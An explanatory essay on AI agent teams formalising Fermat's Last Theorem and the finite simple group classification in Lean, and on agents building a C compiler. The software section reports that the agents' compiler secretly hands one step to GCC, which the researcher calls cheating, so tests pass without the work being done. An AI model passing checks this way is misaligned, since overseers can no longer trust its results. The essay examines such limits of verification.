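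Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The project succeeded after it moved to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, had built. Prove2Me keeps a shared graph of all the statements to be proved. An agent that can't prove a statement directly can propose smaller statements and prove that they imply it. Other agents can look up the statements that are still open and work on them.

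Lean catches errors at most of the places where they enter a decomposition tree. It rejects a wrong proof of a leaf, and it rejects a merge if the smaller statements don't imply the larger one. An agent can fail a hundred times without harming the final result, because no failed attempt passes to the next level. A statement in Lean also has to contain all its assumptions, which makes it the kind of self-contained subtask that factored cognition requires.

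The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being correct and nobody checked them, the chance that all were correct would be about one in seven trillion. Because Lean checked the proofs, the agents needed neither extreme reliability nor the voting that MAKER used to complete a million moves.

A false statement can still enter the tree. An agent may split a theorem into two lemmas (smaller statements that help to prove a larger one), one of which is false. Lean will accept the split because the two lemmas together would imply the theorem. The mistake can't produce a false result at the root, since nobody can prove the false lemma, but agents may waste days trying. Other agents therefore usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on it.

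These reviews were fallible. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives several examples from the eleven days:

- On the ninth day, an agent found that a statement in one branch was false as written. The agents corrected it and completed the whole branch in less than three hours.
- On the last morning, a reviewer admitted to having passed a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about.
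- That evening, an agent objected to a different lemma that had passed review. The reviewer rechecked the argument and found a step that cancelled a multiplication where this was not valid.

The size of a subtask was also hard to judge. The project estimated that one lemma would take a few days, until an agent noticed that it depended on a theorem estimated to take months. Other estimates were much too high. One step labelled "weeks" took a little over two hours.

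These examples don't show how often reviewers made mistakes. Claude chose most of the published excerpts, and Anthropic has not independently verified the mathematical claims in them.

### What the checker can miss

On the evening of the eleventh day, the platform marked the theorem as proved. The check was still incomplete, because Prove2Me tests each proof separately and assumes the statements below it are true. Two theorems that rely on each other can therefore both pass although neither has been proved. To rule this out, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built the whole tree as a single project. That build would have failed if any part had been missing or had relied on an extra assumption. Two outside programs then confirmed the result.

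Proof checkers cannot verify that a statement means what people intended. This is a small problem for Fermat's Last Theorem because the final statement fits on one line, a person wrote it, and one of the outside programs confirmed that it matched a separate reference version. Even if the agents had defined some intermediate concept oddly, the proof of that line would still be valid. But the agents proved only restricted versions of several famous theorems along the way, so a mathematician who relied on the theorems' names alone could be misled.

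Definitions matter more in the second large project, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom Math published in October 2026. Groups describe symmetry, and the simple ones are the building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem lists them: the cyclic groups of prime order, the alternating groups, sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, and 26 exceptions. Someone has to confirm that each entry is defined correctly to know that Lean has checked the right theorem. If one definition were too broad, Lean could accept a proof of a much weaker theorem.

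Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days, starting from a blueprint based on the published proof, and that the agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. According to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, the system divided the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks.

The original proof came from splitting the problem into a very large tree of subtasks. About 100 mathematicians wrote it over several decades, in more than 500 articles and roughly 15,000 pages. When they announced in 1983 that it was complete, one part was missing, and filling the gap took until 2004 and another 1,221 pages. Axiom found many small errors and 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, about one such departure for every 440 pages.

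The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends. The group PSL₂(49) is a counterexample to a key claim in an argument that Walter published in 1986. Axiom worked with the group theorists Lyons and Solomon on a repair, which required a new theorem building on Solomon's work from 1976. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) says that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

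An error went uncorrected for 40 years in a field full of experts, yet the final result was still correct. The formula pⁿ, which assumes that every error is fatal, predicts a much worse outcome for a proof of this size. This may be partly because mathematicians usually have several reasons to believe a theorem before they finish proving it, so a mistake in the proof often leaves the theorem true.

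Lean checks only correctness, and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is poor in other respects. By Claude's own assessment, about two in five of the theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. The agents had proved each theorem in isolation, so duplication did not hinder them. The files are also fragile, and 19% of them needed individual repairs after an update of Lean and its main library. Axiom's next project, *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, shows that this is avoidable. Its 16 million lines form one reusable library, with every entry linked to the textbook passage it formalises.

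### Software, where tests replace proofs

Most work has no proof checker. Software comes closest because its tests can run automatically, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The project took two weeks, cost nearly $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler passed 99% of most test suites and could build the kernel, the central part of the Linux operating system.

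Carlini put most of his effort into the tests. He found that they had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. He added stricter automatic tests, but new features and fixes kept breaking things.

The agents worked well in parallel as long as there were many separate tests to fix. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by having GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the kernel's files and the new compiler only a random selection. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files the new compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different bugs.

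Even then, some pairs of files failed together although each file worked on its own. Testing each file alone can't reveal such faults, and a program with 1,000 files has almost 500,000 pairs to test. In Lean, by contrast, two proofs that are each correct for their statements also work together, because the statements specify everything that one proof may assume about another.

Tests can also pass for the wrong reason. Linux needs a small piece of code to start up on ordinary PC processors, and the agents' compiler produced a version that was too large. So it calls GCC for this step, which Carlini describes as cheating. A test that checks only whether Linux starts would not detect this.

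### What the records leave out

Successful projects are more likely to be published than failed ones. Anthropic and Axiom wrote the main accounts of their own work, and both have an interest in showing what their systems can do. Anthropic mentions that several early attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed, but not how many or how far each got.

Both proofs also followed splits that mathematicians had already worked out. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, says in The Next Web's report that we learn nothing about mathematics from the agents' result, but a great deal about formalisation. Because the agents started with a known split, their result is weak evidence about whether they can find a good one themselves.

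No one has run such a project several times with trees of different depths. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes the closest thing to a repetition. In November 2026, one lead agent and 999 helpers proved Fermat's Last Theorem again in 28.7 hours, without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. They coordinated through an ordinary shared database, used a third as many output tokens as the earlier project, and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

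But the agents received 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so the first split of the task had already been made. They also ran on a newer model. Because these changes came together, it is impossible to tell how much the larger team, the better model or the ready-made split contributed. More than half of the earlier runs with 100 agents on a single machine had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran short, so those interruptions provide no evidence about how errors grow either.
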